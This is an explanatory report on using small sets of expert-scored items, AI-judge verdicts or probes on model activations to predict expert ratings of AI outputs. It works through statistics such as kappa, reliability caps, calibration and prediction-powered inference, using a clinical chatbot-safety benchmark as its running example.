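# Predicting expert human judgements of AI behaviour from model internals or small labelled sets

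## What is being predicted, and from what?

Expert judgement is the usual standard for evaluating what AI systems write and do in fields such as medicine, law and mental health care. But expert assessments are slow and expensive, and AI systems produce far more text than any panel of specialists can read. Researchers therefore start from a small set of outputs that experts have scored and try to predict how the same experts would judge the rest. Some take the scores of an *AI judge*, a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems, and use the expert scores to correct them. Others fit a formula that predicts the expert scores from the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the text.

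Suppose that clinicians have scored 100 chatbot transcripts for safety, and 10,000 more await assessment. In a similar case, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 conversations between general-purpose chatbots and language models that played users at various levels of suicide risk. Three of six licensed clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. This produced 1,350 ratings. At the same rate, 10,000 transcripts would require 150,000 ratings.

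The team then gave the same rubric to an AI judge. The scores it gave, its *verdicts*, agreed well with the clinicians' consensus (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). All ten authors and all six clinicians work for Spring Health, the company that publishes the benchmark, so an outside replication would be useful. Even if the figure holds up, whether this agreement is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the other 10,000 transcripts.

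### One transcript, an average, or a ranking

Suppose the clinicians would call 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts unsafe if they had time to read them all. A predictor that misses 200 of those and wrongly flags 200 safe ones still gets the unsafe share right, at 10%, because the errors cancel. It is much less useful for finding the dangerous conversations, because it misses a fifth of them. That miss rate is realistic, since the four AI judges that Bentley and colleagues tested caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the worst category, "High Potential for Harm".

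Predicting the score of one item is thus the most demanding use, because errors cannot cancel out. Estimating an average is easier, since the individual errors can be large as long as they are not biased in one direction, or someone has measured the bias and subtracted it. The 100 scored transcripts alone could also give an average, but only a rough one. If 10 of them are unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share of all transcripts runs from about 5% to 18%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) narrows such intervals by combining many machine scores with a small random sample of human scores.

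A predictor can rank systems correctly despite misjudging their unsafe rates, as long as its error is the same for each. It can get the order wrong when the error depends on the *acting model*, the AI system under assessment. Suppose chatbots A and B have true unsafe rates of 8% and 12%. A predictor that overstates both rates by 5 percentage points still puts A ahead. If it overstates A's rate by 6 points and B's by only 1, perhaps because A writes longer answers, the estimates become 14% and 13% and the order reverses. The clinical data show some sign that error depends on the acting model. Agreement between the AI judge and the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. However, there were only 30 conversations per chatbot, and lower agreement does not necessarily mean that the judge's errors tend in one direction.

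*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives different measures for different uses of an AI judge. For content filtering, it measures how often the judge makes the same allow-or-suppress decision as the human raters (anyone who scores outputs, expert or not). For averages, it measures the difference between the shares of outputs flagged by the judge and by the raters. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

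### What an AI judge emits and what a model computes

The simplest predictor is the AI judge's verdict. Uncorrected verdicts may be more lenient than the clinicians' scores, or may give credit for things that clinicians ignore. A researcher with 100 expert scores can compare them with the judge's verdicts on the same items, estimate how the judge errs, and adjust its verdicts on the remaining 10,000. The number of human-scored items available for fitting and testing is the *label budget*. Using verdicts requires no access to the judge's internals, so anyone who can send text to a commercial model can do it.

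The other source is the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally before it produces a verdict. A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before it, so the vector for a full stop at the end of a reply can carry information about the whole reply. These vectors are the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. If the prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5, this step reduces thousands of numbers to a single digit, and some information that bears on quality may be lost.

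A *probe* predicts the expert score from a model's activations. In its usual linear form, it multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the products to get a predicted score. The researcher chooses the weights so that the predicted scores match the expert scores as closely as possible on the labelled transcripts, and leaves the language model unchanged, or "frozen". The model whose activations the probe uses is the *reader model*. It may be the AI judge, the acting model, or a third model that only processes the transcript. The researcher needs access to the activations, which in practice usually means using a model with openly published weights.

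If a vector holds 4,096 numbers and there are 100 labelled transcripts, the probe has about forty weights for each example and can match the labels perfectly without learning anything general. Much therefore depends on how researchers fit the probe and which transcripts they test it on. A probe can also rely on a *surface feature*, such as the length or formatting of a reply, that happens to go with high scores in the labelled set.

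A probe that predicts human labels well on new transcripts shows that the judge's activations carry information about those labels, but not that the judge used it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found that probes often agree with human labels better than the same judges' verdicts do. Their experiments support the claims that a probe can decode the human preference from the activations and that changing the activations changes the verdict, but leave open whether the judge used the decoded information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a judge will reverse its choice when the two answers swap places, and likewise claims predictive signal but not causal use. For the clinicians' backlog, a probe that forecasts their scores is useful whether or not the judge used the same information.

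### How to measure agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the predictor and the rater give the same label. It makes a predictor look better than it is when one label is rare. In the example above, a predictor that labels every transcript safe scores 90% but misses every unsafe one.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement would arise by chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One of them calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

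(0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

The predictor that labels every transcript safe has a kappa of 0. The one that missed 200 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged 200 safe ones has an accuracy of 96% and a kappa of 0.78. The 0.81 in the clinical study is a Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement and can be used with more than two raters.

For numerical scores, researchers more often report a correlation. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. *Spearman correlation* does the same for their ranks, so it depends only on how each set orders the items. Neither changes if one set of scores is raised by a constant amount. Suppose that clinicians give five transcripts 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and an AI judge gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both correlations are 1.0, even though the judge scores every transcript 3 points too high.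 If anything below 5 counts as unsafe, the judge misses all three transcripts that the clinicians flag.

Some versions of the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can detect this. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest (here, real differences between transcripts) divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. The "consistency" version leaves a constant offset out of the unwanted variance and equals 1.0 for the five transcripts. The "absolute agreement" version includes the offset and equals 0.36. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both whenever there is bias. A large gap between them suggests bias.

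Real AI judges show such offsets. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had similarly low Pearson correlations with human ratings (0.275 and 0.340), but the first overstated scores by 23.04 points on average and the second by 9.54. The direction of an offset can matter as well as its size. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on whether simplified legal sentences keep their meaning, argues that scoring above human judgement is worse than scoring below it, because a strict metric does not let bad simplifications through. Likewise, a judge that rates transcripts as safer than humans do can let unsafe ones through.

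Researchers usually report the performance of rare-event detectors as an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two unsafe transcripts get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe transcript scores higher in five of the six unsafe–safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Like a rank correlation, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and it doesn't determine where to set the threshold for raising an alarm.

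The choice of measure can determine which judge a team uses. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the distance between two distributions of ratings, depends on which distribution comes first. In one order, it selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the same filtering decision as the human raters on 61% of comments. In the other, it selected Mistral Small, which did so on 6%. The gap is hard to dismiss, although both figures depend on an assumption about what raters meant by an ambiguous answer option.

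### Why rater noise limits measured success

Expert scores are noisy too. A clinician who gives a transcript a 6 today might have given it a 7 last week, and a colleague might give it a 5. The classical approach treats each observed score as an underlying score plus random error. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between items. If the underlying scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 2.25, reliability is 4 / 6.25, or 0.64.

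Random errors cancel on average when one asks how a predictor and the scores vary together. They do not cancel in the spread of the scores, which they widen, and a correlation divides by that spread. The result goes back to Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*:

correlation with observed scores = correlation with underlying scores × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.64, a predictor that knew every underlying score exactly would correlate at √0.64 = 0.80 with what the clinicians wrote down. That is the cap. More transcripts make the estimate of the correlation more precise but do not lift it. More raters per transcript do, because their errors partly cancel in the average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

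reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three raters and *r* = 0.64 this is 1.92 / 2.28, or 0.84.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Cap on correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Published correlations are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many people scored each item. A predictor that correlates at 0.75 with the underlying scores will correlate at 0.60 with single ratings and at 0.69 with averages of three. Single ratings are often less reliable than in this example. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), averaged ratings of AI-written interpretations were acceptably reliable, but the reliability of one person's ratings was between 0.492 and 0.545, which would cap a predictor's correlation with single ratings at roughly 0.70 to 0.74.

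The cap can be higher than the rate at which humans agree with each other, because both humans' ratings are noisy and a perfect predictor's are not. Two clinicians with reliability 0.64 correlate at 0.64 with each other, while a perfect predictor correlates at 0.80 with either. Similarly, if two raters each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time, and err independently, they agree on 68% of items, while a perfect predictor agrees with each of them on 80%. Mukherjee and Sitaram report a probe that matched the labels of MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, 75.6% of the time, where two humans agreed 64.6% of the time. They rightly don't treat the human figure as a ceiling, but the gap doesn't show that the probe is a better judge than people are. In the clinical study, the AI judge's 0.81 is higher than the 0.77 that individual clinicians reached among themselves,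 but the 0.81 is agreement with a consensus, which is less noisy than any one clinician. When Bentley and colleagues pooled the judge's ratings with those of the individual clinicians, agreement was 0.76.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the underlying scores and to the predictor. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, extend the model to errors that two measurements share, in which case the simple result no longer holds. This could happen here if, for example, tired clinicians and an AI judge both give long replies too much credit. Their scores would then correlate partly because of the shared error, and the observed correlation could exceed the supposed cap. Spearman–Brown assumes that raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent of one another. Three clinicians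 with the same training may share a bias, which averaging their scores will not remove.

Reliability also depends on the items being scored as much as on the people who score them. If the clinicians above scored transcripts that were all fairly similar, the variance of the underlying scores might drop from 4 to 1 while the error variance stayed at 2.25. Reliability would then fall from 0.64 to 0.31, and the cap from 0.80 to 0.55.

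Running the formula backwards, by dividing an observed correlation by the square root of reliability, estimates how well the predictor would correlate with noise-free judgements, but the estimate can be far off. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a paper on psychological testing, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. That simulation used Spearman's full correction, which allows for noise in both measurements. If a predictor will be used as it stands, only the raters' noise should be corrected for, because the predictor's own noise is part of its performance. Reliability is itself an estimate, often from a small sample, and *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the standard confidence interval ignores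 this and is too narrow. The uncorrected figure should always appear beside the corrected one.

Disagreement between raters is not necessarily noise. Guerdan and colleagues point out that raters may differ because an item is ambiguous or because they hold different but defensible standards. Such items may have no single underlying score, in which case an average describes the particular panel that rated them.

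### Four kinds of "human" or "gold" label

All of this assumes that the target is a human score, but papers use the words "human" and "gold" for at least four things. Two of them are expert scores and crowd preferences. An *expert score* comes from someone with professional competence in the subject, such as the clinicians' safety ratings. A *crowd preference* comes from members of the public who choose to take part. On the public website Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Success at predicting these votes is evidence that a method can predict popular taste, and it may or may not carry over to clinical safety.

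Labels *fixed by construction* come from the design of the test material. LLMBar, for instance, contains pairs of answers built so that the better-looking one is worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe all their labels as human, but they average their results over eight benchmarks, including LLMBar and arena votes, so their overall accuracy mixes different kinds of target. The clinical study provides a rare direct check on how much constructed labels can differ from expert judgements. Each simulated user was instructed to show a particular level of suicide risk and of openness about it. Clinicians who read the conversations assigned the intended risk level in 71.6% of their ratings, and the intended level of openness in only 36.5%. When their risk ratings differed from the intended level, they were nearly always lower. A detector trained on the prompts would have learned what the designers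 wanted the conversations to contain.

Finally, some studies use *the score of a stronger model* as the reference. This is cheap but can mislead, because models tend to agree with one another more than with people. The two judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* correlated at 0.531 with each other, well above the correlation of either with the human ratings. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, compares automatic text metrics with an AI judge's scores and, for 45 solutions, with the grades of humans who marked them blind. Metrics that count word overlap with a reference solution correlated at about 0.7 with the human grades, and the AI judge gave high-overlap answers less credit than the human graders did.

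## How much do a few dozen to a few hundred expert scores improve an AI judge?

The simplest way to use the clinicians' 100 scores is to leave the AI judge as it is and fit a formula that predicts from its verdicts how the clinicians would score each of the other 10,000 transcripts.

### Regression on the judge's score

The simplest formula is a straight line. The researcher pairs each judge score with the expert score for the same transcript and picks the line with the smallest squared errors. Suppose it is

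expert score = 1 + 0.6 × judge score

An 8 from the judge then becomes 5.8, a 10 becomes 7 and a 2 becomes 2.2. If the clinicians treat anything below 5 as unsafe, the corrected score falls below 5 whenever the judge's score is below about 6.7. For raising alarms, the correction therefore only moves the threshold on the judge's scale from 5 to about 6.7. Moving the threshold can help a lot. After a regression, the judge in the earlier example that scored every transcript 3 points too high would miss no unsafe ones.

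But the line does nothing for the order. Whichever of two transcripts had the higher judge score still has the higher corrected score, and two transcripts that both got an 8 both get 5.8, however differently the clinicians would rate them. Rank correlation and AUROC stay exactly where they were, and so does Pearson correlation. (A negative slope would reverse the order, but a judge that needs one has bigger problems.)

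The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* rated items too high, and their ratings correlated weakly with the human ratings. They differed from the human ratings by 27.71 and 18.64 points on average. Much of that error came from overrating, which a linear regression would remove, but it would not strengthen the correlations. Even after the best linear correction, the typical error would be 96% and 94% of the standard deviation of the human ratings, so predicting the average human rating for every item would be almost as accurate.

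It therefore helps to know which kind of error a judge makes before using labels to correct it. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screens judges in two steps. A judge must first reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, and its average Cohen's kappa must then be close to the 0.801 that humans reach among themselves. Regression may correct a judge that fails only the second test, but it can't correct one that fails the first.

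### What additional inputs cost

To change the order, the formula needs something besides the judge's overall score. Suppose the judge gives long transcripts too much credit, and the fitted formula is

expert score = 2 + 0.6 × judge score − 0.3 × length in hundreds of words

Transcript A has a judge score of 8 and is 600 words long, so its predicted score is 5.0. Transcript B has a judge score of 7 and is 200 words long, so its predicted score is 5.6, and it now ranks above A. The prediction can also use separate scores for each rubric item, or verdicts from several judges, in the same way it uses length.

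Each additional input adds a weight to estimate, which requires more labels. The table shows how much larger the squared error on new items is, on average, than if the researcher knew the best weights in advance. The figures come from standard theory for ordinary regression with normally distributed inputs.

| Labels | 1 input | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 45% | 136% |
| 40 | 5% | 18% | 39% |
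| 80 | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| 160 | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 320 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

With one input, going beyond 80 labels hardly improves the formula. With ten inputs, a formula fitted to 20 labels has more than double the lowest squared error those inputs allow. At 40 labels, going from one input to five improves predictions only if the four new inputs remove at least 11% of the squared error that the judge's score leaves. At 320 labels, removing 1.3% is enough. Methods that shrink the weights towards zero do better than these figures, but the same trade-off applies.

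### Bridge

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more careful version of this regression, called Bridge. It treats ratings as ordered categories, because the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5.

The model starts from a *latent human score*, a position on a continuous line that nobody observes directly. Cutoffs divide the line into ratings. An output far above the top cutoff will probably get a 5, and one close to a cutoff could go either way. The judge has its own cutoffs and its own latent score for the same output, and the two latent scores are linked by

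judge's latent score = β × human latent score + γ · X

Here X is a list of *covariates*, measurable properties of the output such as its length or its use of bold text. The weights γ describe how the judge's scores systematically differ from people's. A negative weight for length means the judge scores long answers lower than people would.

Fitting takes three steps. First, the researcher obtains the probability that the judge assigns to each possible rating, which contains more information than a single verdict. Some commercial models report these probabilities. For a judge that reasons before it scores, the team sampled 50 evaluations of each output and counted the ratings. Second, the researcher finds the latent scores and cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. Third, using human labels for the first time, the researcher fits an ordered logistic regression that predicts the human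 ratings from the judge's latent scores and the covariates.

In the simplest case, the rating is just "safe" or "unsafe" and there are no covariates. If the judge puts the probability of "safe" at 90%, its latent score is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If the human labels give β = 2 and a human cutoff of 0.5, the predicted human latent score is 2.20/2, or 1.10, which is 0.60 above the cutoff. The logistic function turns 0.60 into a 65% probability that a clinician would call the transcript safe, compared with the judge's 90%.

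Like the straight line, Bridge without covariates cannot reorder the latent scores as long as β is positive. It can still raise accuracy by moving the cutoffs so that more outputs fall in the right category, and it can make the probabilities better calibrated.

Polo and colleagues tested this version with six judges, from the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. They used human ratings of 2,780 BigGen Bench responses on a five-point scale and a sample of 5,000 crowd preference votes from Chatbot Arena. Neither set came from a panel of specialists like the clinicians. The team fitted each method on 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labels, repeated this with ten random draws, and tested on held-out data. For BigGen Bench, the test questions were also new.

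Bridge and a plain logistic regression on the judges' raw probabilities beat the raw probabilities on both data sets, in accuracy and in the quality of the probabilities. Bridge never did worse than the logistic regression, and it was clearly better on BigGen Bench. Polo and colleagues present the learning curves only as graphs, so the curves support a ranking of the methods better than a claim about gain per label. For a five-point scale, this version has five numbers to estimate (four cutoffs and β), so by the arithmetic above, most of the benefit should arrive by about 80 to 160 labels.

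Pasting the scored examples into the judge's prompt, the popular alternative, helped only slightly. The test was small, with one judge (GPT-4o-mini), one random split and at most 80 examples, so stronger judges might make better use of examples. Still, the regression takes less compute, since the model has to process a prompt with 80 examples again for every new item.

Adding covariates further improved the predicted probabilities on both data sets and improved accuracy mainly on Chatbot Arena, but the biggest gains came without them. The covariates also showed that all six judges scored long answers lower than humans did on both data sets, which is the opposite of the length example above and of a well-known finding that AI judges favour long answers. Deducting points for length would have made these judges worse, so a team has to use its labels to determine whether to add or deduct points.

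A few hundred labels are rarely enough to find how a judge deviates from human raters, though. Using a tenth of the BigGen Bench data, at most 278 ratings, Polo and colleagues detected only 14% of the deviations that were statistically significant in the full data. With half the data they detected 60%. On Chatbot Arena they detected 8% with a tenth of the data, up to 500 votes. The weights are also hard to interpret individually. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to mark down responses with headers, the estimated penalty was 1.01 for headers but 3.06 for lists. The covariates can still improve predictions in such a case, but they are a poor guide to why the judge deviates.

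### The judge's written evaluation

Many judges write a critique before they give a score, and the critique may contain information that the score leaves out. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo et al., 2025) regresses human scores on a judge's written evaluation. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) classes these models as lightweight regressions that align a judge's scores with human preferences, the same family as Bridge.

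The obstacle is again the number of inputs. A regression on text usually represents each text as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and 100 labels are too few to estimate that many weights without strong shrinkage. Probes on a judge's activations have the same problem. Polo and colleagues considered using such vectors as covariates in Bridge and thought it possible with enough data, but saw no clear advantage.

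### Building new criteria from under 100 labels

Another option is to use a few well-chosen inputs. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a task description and some human feedback, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down. A language model proposes criteria that might explain the feedback, and each criterion becomes the prompt for a separate AI judge. By default the system creates 17 such judges. It adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing text metrics and keeps the 30 that look most relevant to the task.

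Thirty inputs are too many for ordinary regression on 80 labels, so the team uses *partial least squares*. This method finds the one weighted combination of inputs that varies most closely with the human labels, and it works even when inputs overlap or outnumber the labels. The system keeps the five inputs with the largest weights and fits the combination again. It then drops any generated criterion with a negative weight, because a negative weight on a measure of quality is probably due to chance in the sample.

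Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks and measured success by Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the share of item pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The results below compare the method with a single judge that received the human raters' original instructions.

| Task and human signal | Judge alone, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Judge alone, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
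|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences, rated 1–100 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness, rated 1–5 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions, thumbs up or down | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code edits, accepted or rejected | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans, rated 1–5 | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

Kendall's tau depends only on order, so correcting the single judge's scores with a straight line would not change its tau values. The gains come from new criteria. On the product descriptions, with 57 training examples and Qwen3-32B, tau rose from 0.272 to 0.382, which is equivalent to ordering about 69% of pairs correctly instead of 64%. This is a 40% relative improvement, although the figure in the paper's abstract and table caption is 33.4%. The raters were mostly users or annotators. The people who accepted or rejected code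 edits were probably the closest to experts, and even the improved correlations with their decisions are very low.

On the travel plans, however, with only 37 training examples, the method made the GPT-4o-mini judge worse than useless, and its results varied widely between runs. On chatbot helpfulness, the best single existing metric, chosen by its correlation on validation data, reached 0.327, close to the 0.342 from the whole procedure. For some tasks, much of the benefit of labels comes from using them to choose a good existing metric.

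Fine-tuning on the labels helped little. A small language model trained directly to predict the human scores stayed below 0.08 on four of the five tasks.

The team also varied the number of labels on three of the tasks, from 5 to 160 on the sentences and from 5 to 640 on the other two. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels in all three. With fewer, results varied widely from one sample to the next, and on the code edits the system did better at 10 and 20 labels when it used only the generated criteria, without the bank of existing metrics. Above 80, using both was better on all three tasks. This is to be expected, since weak candidates do more harm when there are few labels to identify them. The levelling off is specific to this procedure, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that a better one might make use of more data. They also found that criteria developed with one model worked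 less well when another model applied them, so a team that replaces its judge should expect to repeat the fitting.

### Combining a panel of judges

If one judge is noisy, several might compensate for each other. Li argues that with some labelled data, it is better to keep all the judges and calibrate the result than to follow the usual advice of keeping only the most accurate ones. *Calibrating* means adjusting the predicted probabilities so that, for example, predictions of 80% come true about 80% of the time.

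Each judge says which of two answers is better, and the labelled pairs show how often it is right. Its vote then gets a weight of

ln((number right + 1) / (number wrong + 1))

Suppose there are 40 labelled pairs. A judge that gets 30 right has a weight of ln(31/11), or 1.04. One that gets 20 right has a weight of 0, so its votes have no effect. One that gets only 12 right has a weight of −0.80, so its vote for answer B counts as evidence for answer A. If the first judge votes for A and the third for B, the total in favour of A is 1.84, which gives A a probability of 86%. *Beta calibration* then corrects the panel's probabilities using a curve with three adjustable numbers.

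In theory, keeping every judge can't hurt if you know exactly how their votes relate to the truth. A judge that is right 30% of the time is then as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. But 100 labels are too few to learn that relationship exactly. The weights are also calculated as if the judges were independent, and many AI judges are variants of the same few models.

Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the best three, five or ten on four benchmarks. The labels record which answer is correct or preferred by the benchmark's design, so they are not expert scores. The main comparison used half of each benchmark as calibration data, which was 175 pairs for the smallest. Li measured log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

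Before calibration, the best three judges did better than the full panel of 38 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers. The best three were right 80.3% of the time with a log loss of 0.501, while the full panel was right 73.9% of the time with a log loss of 1.224. The panel's log loss was worse than guessing because adding up the votes of related judges made its predictions far too confident. After calibration, the full panel had a log loss of 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the best five. It also beat the best three and the best five on the other three benchmarks.

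The calibrated figures look unreliable. On held-out JudgeBench pairs, beta calibration raised the accuracy of the full panel from 74.0% to 100%, and that of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. But the calibration uses only the panel's probability for each pair, and it largely preserves the order of those probabilities. It can therefore reach 100% only if a single threshold already separates the pairs where A is right from those where B is right. That is very unlikely when the panel favours the wrong answer in a quarter or more of the pairs.

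A likelier explanation is that nearly all the labels had the same value, for instance because the data listed the correct answer first in every pair. A formula that always outputs a number close to 1 would then score 100% without using any information about the answers. Two other results are consistent with this. The calibrated probabilities cluster above 0.8, and more flexible calibration curves reached a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest value that Li's limits on the probabilities permit. Li attributes those scores to memorising the calibration set, but memorising labels should make predictions on new pairs worse. If nearly all the labels were the same, the gap between 0.016 and 0.019 reflects how close to 1 each formula's output was, and is not evidence for or against selecting judges.

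The learning curve has a similar problem. On JudgeBench, the log loss dropped from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30, and then barely moved. At 20 labels, the results for beta calibration equal those for a simpler one-parameter method to three decimals on all four benchmarks, so the drop looks more like the program switching methods at a set sample size than a gain from ten more labels. Li attributes it to needing about 30 labels to estimate the calibration curve's three parameters.

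The results before calibration do not have this weakness, and they favour a small panel of good judges. But when labels are few, the selected judges can look better than they are. If 38 judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, the top scorer on 100 labelled pairs would still get about 80% of them right by luck. A team that picks judges this way needs other labelled items to measure how accurate they are.

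## How can a small scored sample correct an estimated average?

A team deciding whether to release a chatbot may only need to know what share of its transcripts clinicians would call unsafe. An inaccurate automated judge can still help estimate that share, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the judge flags 30% of transcripts and its false alarms exceed its misses by 4 percentage points, the true share is 26%. The team can estimate that excess by having clinicians score a small random sample of the transcripts.

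### Subtracting the judge's average error

PPI in its basic form needs two sets of transcripts. The judge labels *n* transcripts that no expert has read, and it also labels *m* transcripts that experts have scored. With 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the estimate of the unsafe share is

judge's mean on the *n* items − mean of (judge − expert) on the *m* items

A false positive counts as +1 in the second mean and a false negative as −1. The subtraction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. A bad judge costs precision instead. If the two sets are independent random samples and *p* is the share the judge flags, the variance of the estimate is

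*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + Var(judge − expert)/*m*

The square root of this is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.

Take *n* = 1,000 and *m* = 100, with a judge that flags 30% of each set. Suppose that in the scored sample the judge makes 6 false positives and 2 false negatives. Its mean error is 0.04, so the estimate is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. The errors have a variance of 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784, which gives

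0.3 × 0.7/1,000 + 0.0784/100 = 0.00021 + 0.00078 = 0.00099

and a standard error of 0.032. The clinicians' 100 scores alone also give 0.26, but with a standard error of 0.044. To match the combined estimate without the judge, the clinicians would have to score about 94 more transcripts.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 scored transcripts. Unlimited further verdicts would lower the standard error only to 0.028, while another 100 expert scores would lower it to 0.025.

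If the judge instead makes 14 false positives and 4 false negatives, the mean error is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.20. The errors have a variance of 0.17, so the standard error is √(0.00021 + 0.0017), or 0.044. Although this judge agrees with the clinicians on 82% of transcripts, the team would get a more precise estimate from the clinicians' scores alone, with a standard error of 0.040, than from using the judge this way.

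### Giving a weak judge less weight

PPI++ avoids this by letting the data decide how much the judge counts. Its estimate is

expert mean on the *m* items + λ × (judge's mean on the *n* items − judge's mean on the *m* items)

With λ = 1 this is PPI again, and with λ = 0 it is the expert mean. The judge's bias cancels in the bracket, because it affects both means equally. What remains shows whether the scored sample happens to look worse than the rest. If the judge flags 36 of the 100 scored transcripts but only 30% of the others, the clinicians probably drew too many unsafe ones by chance, and their share should come down. How far it should come down depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the clinicians' scores. The value that minimises the variance is

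λ = Cov(judge, expert) / ((1 + *m*/*n*) × Var(judge))

The better judge above gets a weight of 0.70 and the worse one 0.43. The standard errors fall to 0.028 and 0.034, so even the worse judge now improves on the clinicians' scores alone. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the expert scores gets a weight of zero. In large samples PPI++ therefore never does worse than the expert scores alone, but it can do worse in small samples because the team has to estimate the weight λ from the same few scores.

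As the pool of verdicts grows, the judge multiplies the effective number of expert scores by up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between verdicts and expert scores. For yes-or-no labels and randomly chosen scored items, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that no standard method beats PPI++ in large samples.

When ratings are on a scale, a single weight λ can fit badly. For example, the step from 4 to 5 on the judge's scale may correspond to a much bigger step on the experts'. Chen and colleagues first estimate the average expert score at each judge score, much like the item-level corrections described above, and then apply the PPI correction to those predictions. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship between judge and expert scores was curved, and intervals of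 about the same width when it was linear.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests. Their correction, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* of 1978, uses the judge's *sensitivity* *q*₁ (the share of unsafe transcripts it flags) and its *specificity* *q*₀ (the share of safe ones it passes). If the true unsafe share is θ, the judge will flag a share

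*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The better judge caught 24 of 26 unsafe transcripts and passed 68 of 74 safe ones, so both rates are about 0.92 and θ is again 0.26. For the worse judge, θ is again 0.20. Only the precision differs, as these standard errors from the large-sample formulas show.

| Method | 6 false positives, 2 false negatives | 14 false positives, 4 false negatives |
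|---|---|---|
| Expert scores alone | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| PPI | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| PPI++ | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.037 | 0.066 |

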